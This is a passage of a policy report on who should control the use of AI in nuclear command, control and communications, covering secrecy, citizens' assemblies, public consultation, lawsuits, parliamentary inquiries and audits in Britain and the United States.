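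This argument formally extends to all four kinds of decision, because elected leaders are responsible for each. It is convincing for launch, where somebody must hold the authority in advance, and for doctrine and treaties, which voters and legislators can at least debate. It is much less convincing for software design, because voters cannot delegate, in Dahl's sense, a choice they don't know exists. The governments of China and North Korea cannot use the argument, because their citizens cannot vote them out.

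A government that relies on its legislature for legitimacy also has to keep the legislature informed, and the US government may not have done so with the fail-safe review that Congress ordered.

### Knowledge that takes years to gain

An officer in a warning centre learns over many years what an ordinary radar reading looks like, which faults recur, and how a rival's exercises differ from preparations for war. A member of the public cannot learn this from a week of briefings, and much of it is secret.

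India called AI in nuclear command, control and communications "a very complex subject". On another resolution, which set up a group of experts on verifying disarmament, India asked that "Governmental Experts" do the work because of the nature of the issue. Russia told the committee that it did not intend to join that group and would give no weight to material from it. These two remarks about the group were not about AI, but they suggest that nuclear states trust specialists who answer to them more than they trust other specialists.

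Resolution 80/23 offers some support for keeping these decisions within government. Its clause on technical failures misdescribes automation bias. Switzerland also thought the clause confused ordinary digital risks with those specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. It abstained on the clause but voted for the resolution. In the Assembly, only 104 states supported the clause, while 118 supported the whole text. Defenders of official control can fairly doubt that a panel of citizens could describe these risks correctly in a few weekends when diplomats failed to do so after months of consultation.

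Experience matters most in designing and testing systems and in responding to an alarm. Negotiators also need it to judge what one state could verify on another's territory. It helps with only some questions of doctrine. Specialists know how a lower alert level would affect a missile force's readiness but, as Dahl argued, they have no special knowledge of which risks are worth taking.

Many of the people who understand modern AI work for companies and universities, so the need for expertise doesn't by itself justify India's preference for governmental experts. One possible further justification is accountability, since a government can discipline its own staff more easily than outside experts.

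### Rivals who stay closed

If one state explains its warning system and its rival does not, the rival learns about weaknesses without revealing its own. Public pressure can be just as one-sided. Campaigners can embarrass a British minister through Parliament and the press, but have no comparable way to embarrass North Korea's leaders. A worldwide movement for restraint might therefore affect only the governments that tolerate it.

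The United States complained to the First Committee that China "rapidly and opaquely builds its nuclear forces". Its joint statement with France and Britain also referred to one nuclear state's "opaque build-up". Both remarks were about arsenals, but Patil and Rawat see the same competition in AI, where states keep the progress of their work opaque to hold an edge over their adversaries.

The concern about one-sided openness matters most for rules between states, where it is a reason to exchange information rather than disclose it without getting any in return. It also matters for design, since disclosing technical weaknesses unilaterally could be damaging. It is less relevant to doctrine, part of which democracies already publish without waiting for their rivals, and it hardly affects the question of who should order a launch. Resolution 80/23 partly addresses the concern by asking several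 nuclear states to publish policies, though a closed state could ignore the request with few consequences. Neither Russia nor the three Western opponents gave one-sided openness as a reason for voting against the resolution.

Some disclosures help both sides. A false alarm in Russia could kill millions of Americans, so the United States gains if Russian engineers learn how to prevent one. But information about how to fool a sensor mostly helps an attacker. The democratic advantage Thumfart describes, if real, would also weaken the case for matching a rival's secrecy.

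### Professional caution and internal checks

Defenders of present arrangements also argue that the armed forces already keep humans in control. Nuclear officers spend their careers making sure that a weapon never fires without a valid order, so they have good reason to distrust software that its developers cannot fully explain. Older safeguards, such as coded locks and the two-person rule, also help prevent a faulty program from causing a launch.

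There is some evidence of this caution. Saltini reports that some experts think armed forces are adopting AI more slowly and carefully in nuclear systems than elsewhere, because complex algorithms are unpredictable and opaque. Patil and Rawat note that Chinese strategists have warned against trusting AI too much.

This is reassuring about launch orders but less so about design. The two people who confirm an order check that it is authentic, not that the assessment behind it was right. If software misled the president at minute 12, they would still carry out the mistaken order. Rivalry between states also works against professional caution. Saltini warns that the appeal of an early advantage and the fear of falling behind could lead governments to adopt systems before anyone has verified that they are reliable. Patil and Rawat illustrate this pressure when they praise India's restraint but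 conclude that it must avoid "doctrinal rigidity" and respond with greater agility as other nuclear states change.

### A modern defence of guardianship

A modern defender of guardianship, in Dahl's sense, can argue from the need to avoid irreversible mistakes, without the claim to better moral judgment that the term seems to imply. Democracies can tolerate many mistakes because voters can replace a government whose results they dislike. Elections can't correct a nuclear war, so popular control loses one of its main advantages where the stakes are highest. A state then needs people who will get the decision right the first time. Such guardians would still serve under elected leaders, but they would stay longer than most ministers and remember earlier false alarms.

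Russia's position that nuclear powers should be the main parties to talks about AI in NC3 is a kind of guardianship among states. It would give more than 180 other UN members at most a minor part in discussing a war that could kill their citizens.

The best evidence for the guardians is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is an achievement, but the period is too short to show whether the guardians kept the risk very low or were lucky. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. The guardians' argument from irreversibility can also be used against them, because if a nuclear war destroyed the means of holding a leader to account, as van Buuren expects, citizens would have to hold the leader to account beforehand.

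Democracies already leave some decisions to specialists. Many let an independent central bank set interest rates, because politicians might be tempted to cut rates before an election. The bank usually works towards a public goal and announces its decisions, so citizens can still debate the goal without choosing the rate. A government could likewise announce the goal of its nuclear warning system and let specialists choose the settings.

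### Principles and technical details

Secrecy about codes and vulnerabilities does not by itself justify secrecy about principles. A government could say whether it allows machine learning in early warning, and who must approve a change to the alarm threshold, without revealing any codes or vulnerabilities. Governments already publish some principles. France, Britain, the United States and India each stated one when explaining why they had not supported the resolution, and the American rule that more than one kind of sensor must confirm an attack is public.

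Defenders of secrecy can reply that principles and details are hard to separate in practice. If a government promised to show operators each sensor's report separately, an enemy planner might conclude that jamming one sensor would make the reports disagree and slow the operators down. If it promised not to let learning programs change the alarm threshold, the planner might infer that the threshold stays fixed long enough to discover by experiment. A vaguer promise would give away less, but nobody could check whether the government had kept it. Russia's complaint about undefined terms leads to the same difficulty, because a firm definition of human control would have to describe what the humans and the machines each do.

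The risk of helping an enemy is a good reason to examine each disclosure separately, but not to refuse them all. An enemy gains almost nothing from learning that a minister must approve any change to the threshold, but might gain a great deal from learning the threshold itself. The promise about separate sensor reports falls between these two cases, and someone has to decide whether it is safe to publish. Officials are best placed to know what would help an enemy, but they also benefit when secrecy hides their own mistakes, and outsiders cannot tell which motive is behind a decision to withhold information.

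## How citizens could take part

People who are neither officials nor experts can try to influence decisions about nuclear software by joining a citizens' assembly, answering a public consultation or going to court. Americans have already taken part in consultation on military AI and gone to court over nuclear command systems. There are more detailed proposals for citizens' assemblies, but assemblies have almost no track record on this subject.

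### How a citizens' assembly works

Organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen households and then draw lots among the people who accept. According to Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, organisers match members to the population by characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and social class, and sometimes by relevant attitudes.

People's attitudes to nuclear weapons could strongly affect who takes part. If 30% of a population wanted to give up nuclear weapons, and they were twice as likely as everyone else to accept an invitation, they would fill about 46 of 100 seats. Organisers could prevent this by asking volunteers for their views beforehand and correcting the balance.

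According to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*, members then hear and question experts, advocates and people with a stake in the issue. They discuss the evidence in small groups, led by facilitators who do not work for the commissioning body, and reach conclusions. An advisory group with varied views often oversees the process. In an assembly on nuclear weapons, the choice of witnesses would probably cause the most trouble. Howard (2024), in *Defence, disarmament and deliberative democracy*, calls for a British assembly on defence and wants its members to hear both scientists who study nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause) and sceptics of that research.

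Citizens' assemblies and juries vary in size. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned to advise on reaching net zero emissions, had 108 members, according to the *Evaluation of CAUK*. A jury on AI described in the RSA's *What is a citizens' jury?* had 29. A smaller group gives each member more time to speak but is a poorer guide to what the whole population would conclude from the same evidence. With 100 members, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so chance could easily explain a vote of 52 to 48 but not a two-thirds majority.

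Most assemblies only advise, so their influence depends largely on whether decision-makers have to respond. In the RSA's model, decision-makers respond to the recommendations directly and in public. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes an American assembly on civilian uses of AI that planned to influence policy by publishing a report. A defence ministry could ignore such a report without anyone noticing.

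### The nearest precedents

Organisers around the world have run more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and juries, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* None appears to have dealt with AI in nuclear command, control and communications. In 2024 Howard knew of no citizens' assembly on foreign or defence policy.

Ireland has held many citizens' assemblies on other subjects, and its 2023 public forum on international security came close to being one. The forum's chair, Louise Richardson, called it "participatory democracy". Howard disagrees, because the public could only attend panels and ask experts questions. The organisers did not choose a representative group of citizens or ask one for recommendations.

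The closest case on military AI is much smaller. For *When AI goes to war* (2017), Perez Vallejos, Wortham and Miakinkov ran two juries on autonomous weapons, each with 15 members aged 16 or 17. The jurors watched fictional news reports, including one in which the Islamic State group used drones that chose their own targets and ignored human shields. They argued about whether anyone could switch off a machine that kept learning, and some wanted the United Nations to regulate such weapons. Most of the discussion was hostile to the weapons, though a few jurors thought robots might behave more ethically than people.

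The jurors were thirty teenagers reacting to frightening fiction, so their views are weak evidence of what adults would decide about warning software. They worried that a human controller might be a dictator or have a hidden agenda, but none raised the possibility that a well-meaning controller might make mistakes under pressure or while supervising too many machines. Organisers of an assembly on NC3 would have to watch for the same omission, because participants could recommend keeping a human in the loop without asking whether that person would have time to disagree with the software.

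### Deciding before and after, but not during

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four jobs an assembly on AI might do: stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, diagnosing a technical failure, choosing the response to an emergency, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to the work on values and the later review. Diagnosis needs specialists, speed and sometimes dangerous information. In an emergency, officials have to act, but an assembly could help set limits on their powers in advance.

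This division fits nuclear warning well, although Xiyue writes about AI in general. Years before any alert, an assembly could say whether it feared a missed attack more than a mistaken launch, or that no officer should recommend a launch based on only one kind of sensor, but it could not work out in eight minutes why a satellite was reporting missiles.

The later review is less suited to nuclear weapons. An assembly might not survive a nuclear war, so citizens could review only false alarms, exercises and software changes. They would also need the records, which can stay secret for decades. The assembly would have to do most of its useful work beforehand, unless someone with access to the secrets could report to it.

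### Whether an assembly should bind the government

Pull the Plug, a British campaign group that a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion helped set up in late 2025, wants citizens' assemblies to be legally binding rather than advisory, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* On 28 February 2026 it marched through London in a coalition that included Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies (PauseAI, 2026). The marchers asked the government to "back binding Citizens’ Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions", as MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reported. Their demand covers AI in general, not nuclear weapons in particular.

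One objection is that many people have been badly wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, so giving the public binding power over another technical subject could be disastrous. Supporters answer that assembly members, unlike people answering an opinion poll, question experts before they decide and are paid for their time, so their conclusions may differ from the views they arrived with.

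That answer deals with ignorance but not accountability, since voters still could not remove the members. If secrecy kept members from seeing how a warning system performs, they might recommend banning all machine learning from it, including a program that prevents false alarms. A government that had promised to follow their recommendations would then have to remove the program or break its promise. Requiring the government only to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation would avoid this problem, while still making it harder for officials to ignore the recommendations.

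### Deliberation across borders

A national assembly leaves out most of the people a nuclear war would kill. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* offers five options for including them. Davies wrote the report for Connected by Data, a British organisation that wants the public to have more say over data and AI, and summarised the options in *OpenGovHub discussion*. The options concern AI in general, so the right-hand column adds a possible nuclear use for each.

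| Option | How it works | Possible use for nuclear AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels comment on scientific reports or summits and may send delegates | Panels question the ban treaty's Scientific Advisory Group before it reports |
| Global assembly | Organisers choose members by lot across countries, and communities hold their own assemblies alongside | Members say which nuclear tasks people should keep |
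| Distributed dialogue | Local partners hold discussions on a common plan, and a global report combines them | Groups in nuclear and non-nuclear states discuss the same false alarm |
| Collective intelligence | Digital platforms gather views from large numbers of people | People in many countries comment on a draft national policy |
| Commissioning body | A group of experts pays existing assemblies to take up questions about AI | A standing national assembly spends a weekend on warning software |

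The global assembly comes closest to giving everyone at risk a say. If its 100 members matched the world's population by nationality, about four would be American and two Russian. But organisers could hardly recruit freely in North Korea, and Russian or Chinese members might fear punishment for criticising their governments. The commissioning body would be much easier to set up, though standing assemblies exist mainly in countries without nuclear weapons of their own.

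A global assembly also needs someone to receive its recommendations. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent assembly launched in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. Its organisers planned to begin on AI in early 2026, after work on climate change, and recognised the need to attach it to existing institutions. For nuclear AI, the natural recipient would be the UN General Assembly, but most nuclear-armed states voted against resolution 80/23 and would probably not feel obliged to reply.

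Some supporters of assemblies think there is no time to build one. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues for a worldwide consultation held mainly online, because nothing else would be fast enough. Organisers could use AI to summarise the answers, but Weinberg's *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) warns that such summaries tend to lose unusual views. If 200 of 10,000 comments raise a distinct concern, the software may merge them into a vaguer category or drop them. A consultation on warning systems could lose its most useful comment this way, since it might come from a single retired radar operator. The case for haste is also weaker here than for AI in general, because governments plan NC3 satellites and networks many years ahead.

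### A consultation on military AI

The Pentagon has asked the public about military AI before. In 2018 it asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel that Eric Schmidt then chaired, to propose ethical principles. The board spent 15 months on them. It invited written comments from anyone, held public listening sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities, and talked to experts from companies, universities and government.

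In October 2019 the board recommended that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The defense secretary adopted all five principles in February 2020, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required such weapons to comply with them. That is a good result for a public consultation, but it's hard to say how much the public contributed, because experts and officials were shaping the same text at the same time.

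The Pentagon also changed some of the wording. The board wanted people or automatic mechanisms to be able to shut down a system that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The adopted version kept the ability to shut a system down but referred only to "unintended behavior", dropping "escalatory", the word most relevant to nuclear weapons. None of the five principles mentions nuclear weapons, and since they are departmental policy, a later defense secretary can change them without asking Congress or the people who commented.

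A similar consultation on NC3 would be cheap and quick. The board's listening sessions were open to anyone, so they attracted people who already cared about the subject. Consultation is therefore a reasonable way to collect objections officials had not thought of, but it is a poor measure of what the public wants.

### Suing over launch on warning

In 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked the courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility backed him. He argued that the policy took away Congress's power to declare war and handed the president's decision to a computer.

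A federal district judge dismissed the case that July as a political matter outside the courts' competence. Johnson appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case in July 1985. An unofficial transcript of the hearing in *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985) shows the judges taking his theory seriously. His lawyer told them that false or ambiguous sensor reports had led to 3,703 routine missile conferences in 18 months. One judge put Johnson's argument to the government's lawyer, asking whether a system that could start a war without a human decision needed Congress's approval. The lawyer replied that Congress had approved it by funding the research. He also said the question was whether the issue belonged in court, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black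 Americans.

That November the judges upheld the dismissal for a different reason. They found no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, so a ruling would have been an advisory opinion, which federal courts cannot give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985).

Johnson lost another suit in *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which he argued that "error-prone" computers made an accidental launch more likely. The Ninth Circuit held that he lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to bring a case. It called his injury hypothetical and noted that everyone else shared it. His knowledge of computers did not give him standing. The judges said such complaints belonged with the elected branches, and they did not decide whether the case also raised a political question.

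Neither ruling found launch on warning lawful, but together they make a new suit over AI very difficult. A plaintiff would have to show what the software does, which is secret, and that the government relies on it, which the United States deliberately leaves unclear. The plaintiff would also have to show a particular injury, though an accidental nuclear war would injure nearly everyone. Other courts have been no more willing to hear such cases. In the Second Circuit's *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1985), British peace campaigners and their co-plaintiffs lost a challenge to the deployment of cruise missiles because it raised political questions.

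### Environmental law and the right to a hearing

Plaintiffs have done better when they asked only that proper procedure be followed. The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and to publish the results as far as secrecy allows.

The law's limits became clear when a Catholic peace group challenged 48 new ammunition stores in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that they held any. A lower court ordered the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" study that assumed the weapons were there. On 1 December 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*. It ruled that the Navy did not have to disclose classified information, or write a study merely because the buildings could hold nuclear weapons. If the Navy did propose to store them there, it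 would still have to consider the environmental effects, even if only in a secret document. In a separate opinion, Justice Harry Blackmun stressed that officials should, where feasible, put the secrets in an annex and publish the rest.

One later case concerned an actual NC3 system, GWEN, a network of 300-foot radio towers that the Air Force planned to build to carry orders to nuclear forces during and after a nuclear war. Opposition groups in Oregon and California said the Air Force should have studied whether the network made such a war more likely. In *No Gwen Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear them, partly because their members lived near the planned towers or used the land around them. The court found no exception for national defence in the environmental law, but ruled that the connection between building the towers and a nuclear war was too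 remote for the Air Force to have to study it.

Warning software would be even harder to challenge this way, because installing a program rarely disturbs land. Congress could separately require the Pentagon to assess each new use of AI in NC3 and publish whatever was not secret. It passed a similar law specifically requiring the Air Force to study the MX missile, and in *Romer v. Carlucci* (1988), the Eighth Circuit allowed Colorado and several environmental groups to challenge that study.

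Citizens have used the procedure to challenge plans for producing plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. In 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which makes and maintains American warheads, decided to produce 30 pits a year at Los Alamos in New Mexico and 50 a year at Savannah River in South Carolina (Arms Control Today, *NNSA Assessing Environmental Impact of Pit Production*). Local groups sued, and in September 2024 Judge Mary Geiger Lewis ruled that the agency had "neglected to properly consider the combined effects of their two-site strategy" (ABC News, *US nuclear weapon production sites violated environmental rules, federal judge decides*).

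NNSA agreed in the January 2025 settlement to study pit production nationwide within two and a half years and to hold two rounds of public hearings, according to Tri-Valley CAREs (2025), one of the groups involved. NNSA's timeline, *Plutonium Pit Production PEIS* (2026), lists hearings on the draft study in four states and Washington, DC, in May 2026, and 90 days for written comments, twice the legal minimum. NNSA may not bring nuclear material into the Savannah River plant or install classified equipment in the plant's main building until it publishes a final decision, due by mid-2027.

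These are real gains, but they haven't stopped the programme. In October 2026, with the study unfinished, NNSA set a budget of $23.5 billion for that same building (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). That month, *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) accused the agency of cutting corners on safety to speed up production. People who attended the hearings also lacked some of the evidence. In August, *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study* (Horwath, 2026) reported that Nuclear Watch New Mexico had gone back to court because the government refused to release a study of production at the two sites. The law entitles citizens to a hearing before the final decision, but the agency can spend money in the meantime and then choose the plan it already preferred.

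### An assembly on what machines must never do

An assembly could start from principles instead of a building site. In the hypothetical design below, members of a British assembly would consider only which tasks in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must never be automated. Britain has a precedent, since committees of MPs have already commissioned a large assembly there.

Two Commons committees, on defence and on science, would commission a citizens' assembly, and an independent organisation would run it. The assembly would have 100 members, with quotas for attitudes to nuclear weapons as well as for age, sex, region and class. They would be paid to meet for five weekends over four months. An advisory group would have to agree on the witnesses. The group would include a former warning officer, a machine-learning researcher, a disarmament campaigner and a defender of deterrence.

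Members would consider six tasks.

| Task | What members would have to weigh |
|---|---|
| Separating missile launches from other sources of heat | Software is faster than people, but may discard a real launch |
| Merging sensor reports into one score | Officers get a clearer picture but may lose an independent check |
| Changing the alarm threshold | Fewer missed attacks mean more false alarms |
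| Drafting the options a leader sees | A faster list may leave out a less drastic course |
| Routing an approved order through damaged networks | Software may find a working route, or corrupt the message |
| Ordering a launch | The government already promises that a person will decide |

The first weekend would cover how NC3 works, using public sources. On the second, members would hear witnesses, including psychologists who study how people supervise machines, since the teenage jurors overlooked that problem. On the third, they would sit at mock warning screens with invented data. Half would see each sensor's report separately, half would see a single merged score, and the two halves would then compare their decisions. Organisers would also describe the alarm threshold to some members in terms of attacks detected and to others in terms of attacks missed. If the two groups answered differently,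 as the experiment Dahl cites suggests they might, members would discuss why before voting. Members would spend the last two weekends drafting and voting.

Members would not see classified information, so they could judge principles but not whether a particular program worked. The Ministry of Defence would write a public paper on the six tasks, with a classified annex, along the lines of Blackmun's opinion. A retired judge with a security clearance would read both and tell members whether the public paper was misleading, without revealing what was in the annex. Officials could refuse to answer a question, but the final report would list every refusal.

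Assembly members would place each task in one of three groups: never automate, automate only if a named official can overrule the machine, or automate and report publicly on the results. A decision never to automate a task would need a two-thirds majority, so that a few unusual members could not decide it. The assembly's report would give the votes, the reasons and the minority's views. Members could also reject the question, for example because they thought Britain should have no nuclear weapons. That option would partly address Scarry's worry that the assembly would lend approval to the arsenal, though she would probably still object to holding it.

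Before the first meeting, the defence secretary would promise Parliament to accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation within six months, with reasons. Any secret reasons would go to MPs cleared to read them. Because Britain's warning radar is part of the American network, the defence secretary would also have to state which recommendations needed Washington's agreement and whether ministers would ask for it. A year later, the citizens would meet again to question the defence secretary, who could reject all their recommendations but could not simply reply that a human will always make the decision, because that would address only the last of the six tasks.

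## Whether outsiders can scrutinise secret systems

Legislators, auditors and advisory panels in Britain and the United States have examined secret military systems, some of them nuclear, and published part of what they found. Defenders of secrecy worry that outsiders could not examine nuclear software usefully without learning things that would help an enemy. Past reviews are a better guide to whether this is true than general argument, although most of them concerned conventional weapons or older nuclear technology.

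### One safety target, three levels of secrecy

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) want nuclear states to agree on a maximum acceptable chance of an accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year. Each state could then decide how to stay below the limit. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. The commission explains this kind of rule with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet but can be opened by either a rip-cord or an automatic device.

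Analysts would check whether a state met the limit by drawing an event tree, which starts with how often a fault occurs and multiplies that by the chance that each safeguard fails. In an invented example, warning software produces a convincing false warning of an attack once in ten years. Other systems fail to correct it 1 time in 1,000, officers checking the source data miss it 1 time in 100, and a leader who receives it orders a launch 1 time in 20. The chance of an accidental launch from this fault is then 1 in 20 million a year, which is half the limit.

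If the officers' "source data" has passed through the same software, they might miss half of the errors that reach them, which would raise the chance to 1 in 400,000 a year, 25 times the limit.

| Who could know | What they would know | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The maximum acceptable chance of an accidental launch | An enemy can do almost nothing with it |
| Outsiders with security clearances | The event tree and the tests behind each number | They could find the shared fault |
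| Only those who build, run and repair the system | The exact false signals that fool the software | An enemy could imitate them |

A good deal of useful scrutiny is possible without the most dangerous information. Reviewers have to know how often the software fails, but they can often do their work without learning how to cause a failure.

The risk estimates themselves may be unreliable. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods handle human and organisational failings poorly, and that states may be unable to measure the risk with any confidence. Nobody has data on how often leaders act on false reports of a nuclear attack. A government that claimed to have met the risk target might therefore be relying on a guess, and only people who had seen the underlying analysis could tell.

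### Proceed with Caution

In January 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones and sent in one of the submissions, complained that the committee's members came entirely from the core of the political and military establishment. They included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces who advises three companies with an interest in defence AI.

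The committee's witnesses were more varied, and included the defence procurement minister, a senior general, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Some members thought there were too many campaigners. Lord Hamilton, a former defence minister, told the Lords that he could not see why the committee had heard from so many of them (Hansard, 2024).

The committee called two experts from outside the British government to its public session on nuclear command, and the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records their proposals. Christopher King, of the UN's disarmament office, accepted that an agreement on AI in NC3 might be impossible to verify. He thought it would still reduce risk if every nuclear state joined, especially if they also promised not to interfere with one another's systems. James Johnson, of the University of Aberdeen, suggested requiring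 backup systems, deciding in advance who would be responsible for an AI's mistakes, and banning attacks on NC3 or the satellites that feed it.

None of these proposals depended on secret information. They would help a government write a policy, but Parliament could not use them to find out whether a particular British system was safe. Johnson said that the secrecy of NC3 made it hard to speak candidly about AI's effects.

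The committee's December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, urged caution on autonomous weapons but asked the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI altogether in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The committee's own summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), gives the reasons. AI could leave leaders less time to decide, an enemy could hack it or corrupt its training data, and people might treat statistical correlations as facts.

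It is unclear how much the committee wanted to ban. Its chair, Lord Lisvane, told the Lords that machine learning could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence and protect NC3 from cyberattack. A complete ban would rule out all these uses and, read literally, would also cover the rule-based programs NC3 has contained since the Cold War. In an interview with Army Technology, Lisvane accepted that AI-enabled intelligence gathering might feed into decisions and stressed the risk of handing the decisions themselves to AI. That suggests a narrower ban, which might permit software that merges sensor reports. A list of the AI already in British NC3 would have helped the committee specify which uses to ban.

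The committee also wanted "democratic endorsement" of autonomous weapons, by which it meant greater public understanding, a larger role for Parliament, and public confidence in how the armed forces develop and use the weapons. Citizens would not decide anything themselves. The committee wrote that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability", and pointed out that Parliament already has ways of handling sensitive information.

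### What the government answered

In its February 2024 reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024), the government neither accepted nor openly rejected the proposed ban on AI in NC3. It repeated the 2022 promise of human political control, which leaves ministers free to use AI for anything short of the final decision.

The ministry agreed that parliamentary scrutiny mattered and noted that it had given the committee closed briefings. It promised to share suitable information about secret programmes through "appropriate mechanisms", but did not say what these were. It said that consulting or polling the public at large was "not widespread practice within Defence", and it preferred to hear from academics, civil society groups and its own ethics panel.

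The ministry also refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons because it feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of these weapons. Publishing a definition would give an enemy no technical help, so the ministry was protecting its freedom to develop weapons rather than a military secret. It considered that freedom a matter of national security too. But if governments count a stronger case for regulation as a danger of disclosure, they can call almost any information dangerous.

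Lisvane gave the government's reply "two cheers" when the Lords debated it in April 2024. He welcomed its promises on training and human control, but complained that the government had accepted parliamentary accountability without showing how it would work. The minister, the Earl of Minto, called on other nuclear states to match Britain's commitment to human political control, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought the government had only confirmed a course it had already chosen.

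The Lords had appointed the committee for a single inquiry, so it was not there to follow up. In February 2025 Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked what work was under way on AI in NC3, who was doing it, and whether the government had commissioned research on high-risk uses. According to UK Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the defence minister Lord Coaker replied that only the prime minister could authorise the use of nuclear weapons and that the government did "not discuss detailed nuclear command and control matters". West had not asked for technical details. Coaker confirmed that AI research was continuing, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*. He did not say who was doing it, although naming the organisation need not have revealed any weakness.

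The article's headline goes further than Coaker's answer, which doesn't rule out AI in early warning or decision support, where Britain would be most likely to use it.

Outsiders were still asking for similar things in October 2026, when Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, called for mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain deploys military AI. They were writing about military AI in general, on which the government plans to spend heavily, including more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030.

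### What Congress can forbid and what it can see

The US Congress can do more than the Lords because it controls the Pentagon's budget. Members introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in 2023. It would have barred federal spending on any automated system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control".

Johnson explained to the Lords the arguments for and against the bill. Supporters said that a launch requires judgment and that someone must be responsible for it. They also thought rivals would copy any automated American system. Opponents said the bill would weaken deterrence and slow the president's response. They seem to misread the bill, which restricts automated launch but not software that helps a president understand a warning.

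Johnson was more persuaded by another objection, that Russia and China would have less reason to negotiate about automated launch if the United States renounced it on its own. This argument has since weakened, because China agreed to a joint statement on human control in 2024 even though the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear posture review to keep a human in the loop.

The bill did not become law. Congress instead put a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. According to the statement, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The statement is weaker than the bill because it doesn't ban spending. Under such a ban, an official who paid for a prohibited system would break the law, and auditors could look for the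 payment. The statement also focuses on what happens after the president decides, so it gives little guidance on the software that shapes the decision.

Anyone can read the act, the unclassified parts of the budget and the open testimony of commanders. Members of the relevant committees can also see classified budget documents and question officials in closed session. But they cannot repeat what they learn there, so voters can't easily tell whether a legislator asked hard questions.

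### Auditors and scientists with clearances

Auditors have published some of what they learn about secret systems. In a 2016 report on old government computers, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a system that helped to coordinate American nuclear forces, ran on 1970s hardware and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019. The Pentagon had planned to modernise the system before the report, so the publicity may not have caused the change. But the auditors had described a weakness in a working NC3 system, and no public sign of harm followed.

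In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publicly reported cyber weaknesses in weapon systems without naming the systems. Testers had found serious problems in nearly every system they tested between 2012 and 2017, and in one case they guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Congress learned that the problem was widespread, while an enemy still had to find out which systems to attack. An auditor could similarly report that operators of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) software often failed to notice its errors, without identifying the software or the errors.

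Scientists with security clearances can examine matters too technical for most auditors. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed secret research on how plutonium pits change with age. The government published the main conclusion, that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. Opponents of a new pit factory could then cite the finding without knowing how any warhead worked.

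JASON's review shows that a few public sentences can be useful when readers trust the writers. Because plutonium ages slowly, a finding about it remains useful for years. But a similar finding about warning software might be out of date after the next update, so the scientists would have to review the software regularly.

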